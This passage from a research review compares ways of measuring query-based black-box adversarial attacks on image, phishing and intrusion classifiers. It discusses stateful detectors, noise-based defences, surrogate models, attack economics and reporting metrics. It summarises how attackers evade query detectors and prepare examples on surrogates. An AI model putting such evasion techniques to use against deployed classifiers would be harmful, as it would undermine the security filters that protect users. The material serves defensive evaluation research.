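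An attack that uses fewer queries would not necessarily escape detection. Li and colleagues imitated future attacks by deleting most of the queries, at regular intervals, from recorded attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected every HopSkipJump run and 89% of the Boundary Attack runs. With ten left, it detected 91% of the HopSkipJump runs and 48% of the Boundary Attack runs. These figures are only a rough guide, because a real attack that needed only ten queries might choose them differently. They do suggest that reducing an attack from 300 queries to 50 helps little against a detector that reacts to the seventh query, where the similarity between queries matters more than their number.

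Later research found that attackers can adapt their queries to evade several of these detectors, and that catching more attacks tends to produce more false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of these detectors in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reported false positive rates of up to 42% for earlier detectors and at most 6% for its new detector.

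Both rates are far above the 0.1% that Li and colleagues measured. Their ordinary queries were photographs from standard datasets, and those photographs rarely resemble each other. Consecutive frames from a security camera look alike, so a service that receives many of them would have to accept more false alarms or make its detector less sensitive.

### Randomised responses

A service can also make its answers less reliable near the decision boundary, for instance by adding random noise to each picture before classifying it. A picture near the boundary may then get a different label each time it is submitted. One wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half of the line, so the attack uses its remaining queries on a stretch that doesn't contain the boundary. But the noise also makes the service misclassify some ordinary pictures.

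Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, reduced this side effect by adding noise only when the classifier was unsure. At a boundary between two classes, the two highest confidence scores are equal, so neither can exceed 50%. An attack searching for the boundary therefore has to send low-confidence pictures, while most ordinary pictures get high scores.

They tested the idea against PopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed for unreliable answers, with 20,000 queries per picture. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for one noise level. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which the attack failed.

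| When the service adds noise | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 95% | about 47% |
| Confidence below 80% | 94% | 59% |
| Confidence below 97% | 87% | 64% |
| Always | 82% | 71% |

Adding noise only when confidence was below 80% gave half of the improvement in robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point instead of 13. Each robust accuracy was measured on 100 pictures, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

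On CIFAR-100, the undefended classifier was about 60% accurate. Randomly cropping every image lowered accuracy to 50% and gave a robust accuracy of 46%. Cropping only when confidence was below 60% gave an accuracy of 58% and a robust accuracy of 37%.

On ImageNet, PopSkipJump failed on 97% of images even without a defence, so adding noise could hardly help. SurFree succeeded more often, and Zimmer and colleagues defended against it with JPEG compression, which involves no randomness. Compressing only the images that the classifier labelled with less than 30% confidence raised robust accuracy from 61% to 82%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 81% to 80%.

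These results show how often attacks fail within a fixed query budget, but not how many extra queries a successful attack needs because of the defence. If a defence makes every attack take three times as many queries, some attacks that would have succeeded within the 20,000-query budget will run out of queries. They count as failures, just like attacks that could never succeed. Distinguishing the two would require the success rate at several budgets.

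### When success matters more

The number of queries matters very little if the attacker has a copy of the classifier. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, inside protected hardware that hides its parameters. The attacker can query it as often as they like without the defender seeing the queries or blocking an account, though running time may still limit the attack.

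Developers who test their own classifiers want to know whether an adversarial example exists within some distance of an input. An attack that stops early to save queries may miss one and make the classifier look more robust than it is, so a slower attack that succeeds more often is the better test.

Query cost also matters less when an attacker can reuse an example. If it takes 10,000 queries to get one altered picture past a filter and people then upload it 10,000 times, the attack averages one query per upload. The attacker might reasonably prefer a picture that took twice as many queries but keeps working for longer. A defender can limit reuse by blocking copies of any example it discovers.

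Surrogate models can replace queries altogether. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that their detector misses an attacker who prepares an example on a surrogate and submits only the finished version. In their tests, such examples raised the classifier's error rate from 7.8% to as much as 73.8%. They then trained a classifier on adversarial examples made with several other models. Its error rate was 14.4% on examples from the strongest untargeted attack against the original classifier, about the same as its 14.6% on unaltered pictures. The training thus removed nearly all of that attack's effect but almost doubled the number of mistakes on ordinary pictures, and counting queries would not have measured either change.

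Using a surrogate can still require querying the target. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers needs examples of both flagged and ordinary content, and the target may penalise the flagged ones.

Whether a higher success rate is worth extra queries also depends on what a success is worth. Suppose an attacker has a single input and has to choose between two invented attacks, at $1.50 per 1,000 queries:

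| | Success probability | Queries | Fees | Average profit if success is worth $100 | Average profit if success is worth $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow attack | 90% | 100,000 | $150 | −$60 | $8,850 |
| Quick attack | 45% | 1,000 | $1.50 | $43.50 | $4,498.50 |

The slow attack is the better choice when a success is worth more than $330. A penalty for flagged queries would raise that threshold, perhaps by a lot. If the attacker could try the quick attack on many different inputs, the cost per success would be a better basis for choosing between the attacks.

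Neither query cost nor success rate matters if the altered input cannot exist. Silva and colleagues' repairs undid almost half of HopSkipJump's successes on network records, so researchers need to check the share of feasible examples before comparing query costs.

Query counts also matter little when the attacker gets no answers from the model, as often happens with intrusion detection systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the argument that the most practical attacks on these systems make simple changes without any queries or knowledge of the model. The useful measure for such attacks is how often the first attempt evades detection.

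### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no evidence of a real incident involving an adversarial example. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector it was using. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

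This suggests that most attackers have easier options than a long series of queries. Some don't need to alter an input at all. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who wanted any misclassified image could expect to find one after trying about 13 unaltered ones.

However, the phishing data comes from one company and one month, and a successful attack might never appear in an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Attackers also don't need gradients to search for a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. Pointwise also works without gradients and uses hundreds of queries.

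The classifier is also rarely the only obstacle. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers. The first layers block large-scale activity, including attacks that rely on many queries, and deep learning is applied mostly to the few events that reach the bottom. The final decision depends on several layers and isn't immediate. An attacker may therefore be unable to tell which layer stopped a query, which makes the response much less useful than a classifier's label in a laboratory.

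Query counts also leave out the time experts spend on an attack, as a 2021 contest shows. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing instead of an automated attack. If an expert's time is expensive, the third-placed team may have had the cheaper attack.

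Research papers rarely measure the cost of an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included human effort. Their argument supports ranking attacks by cost, but they treat the number of queries as only one part of that cost.

### Choosing a measure

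Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply whatever prices fit the system they care about. For feasible examples, these are the most useful measures in different situations:

| Situation | Most useful measure |
| --- | --- |
| The service charges the same fee for every query | Total queries per success, including failed runs |
| The service punishes flagged content | Flagged and total queries per success, with the assumed cost ratio |
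| The system locks after a fixed number of attempts | Success rate within that number |
| The service looks for similar queries | Success rate with the detector running, and accounts lost per success |
| The attacker has a copy of the classifier | Success rate after a long run, and running time |
| The attacker can reuse an example | Total cost divided by the expected number of uses |
| The attacker prepares examples on a surrogate | Success rate on the first submission, and the cost of building the surrogate |
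| The attacker gets no answers | Success rate without queries |
| One success is very valuable | Success probability multiplied by the value, minus all costs |
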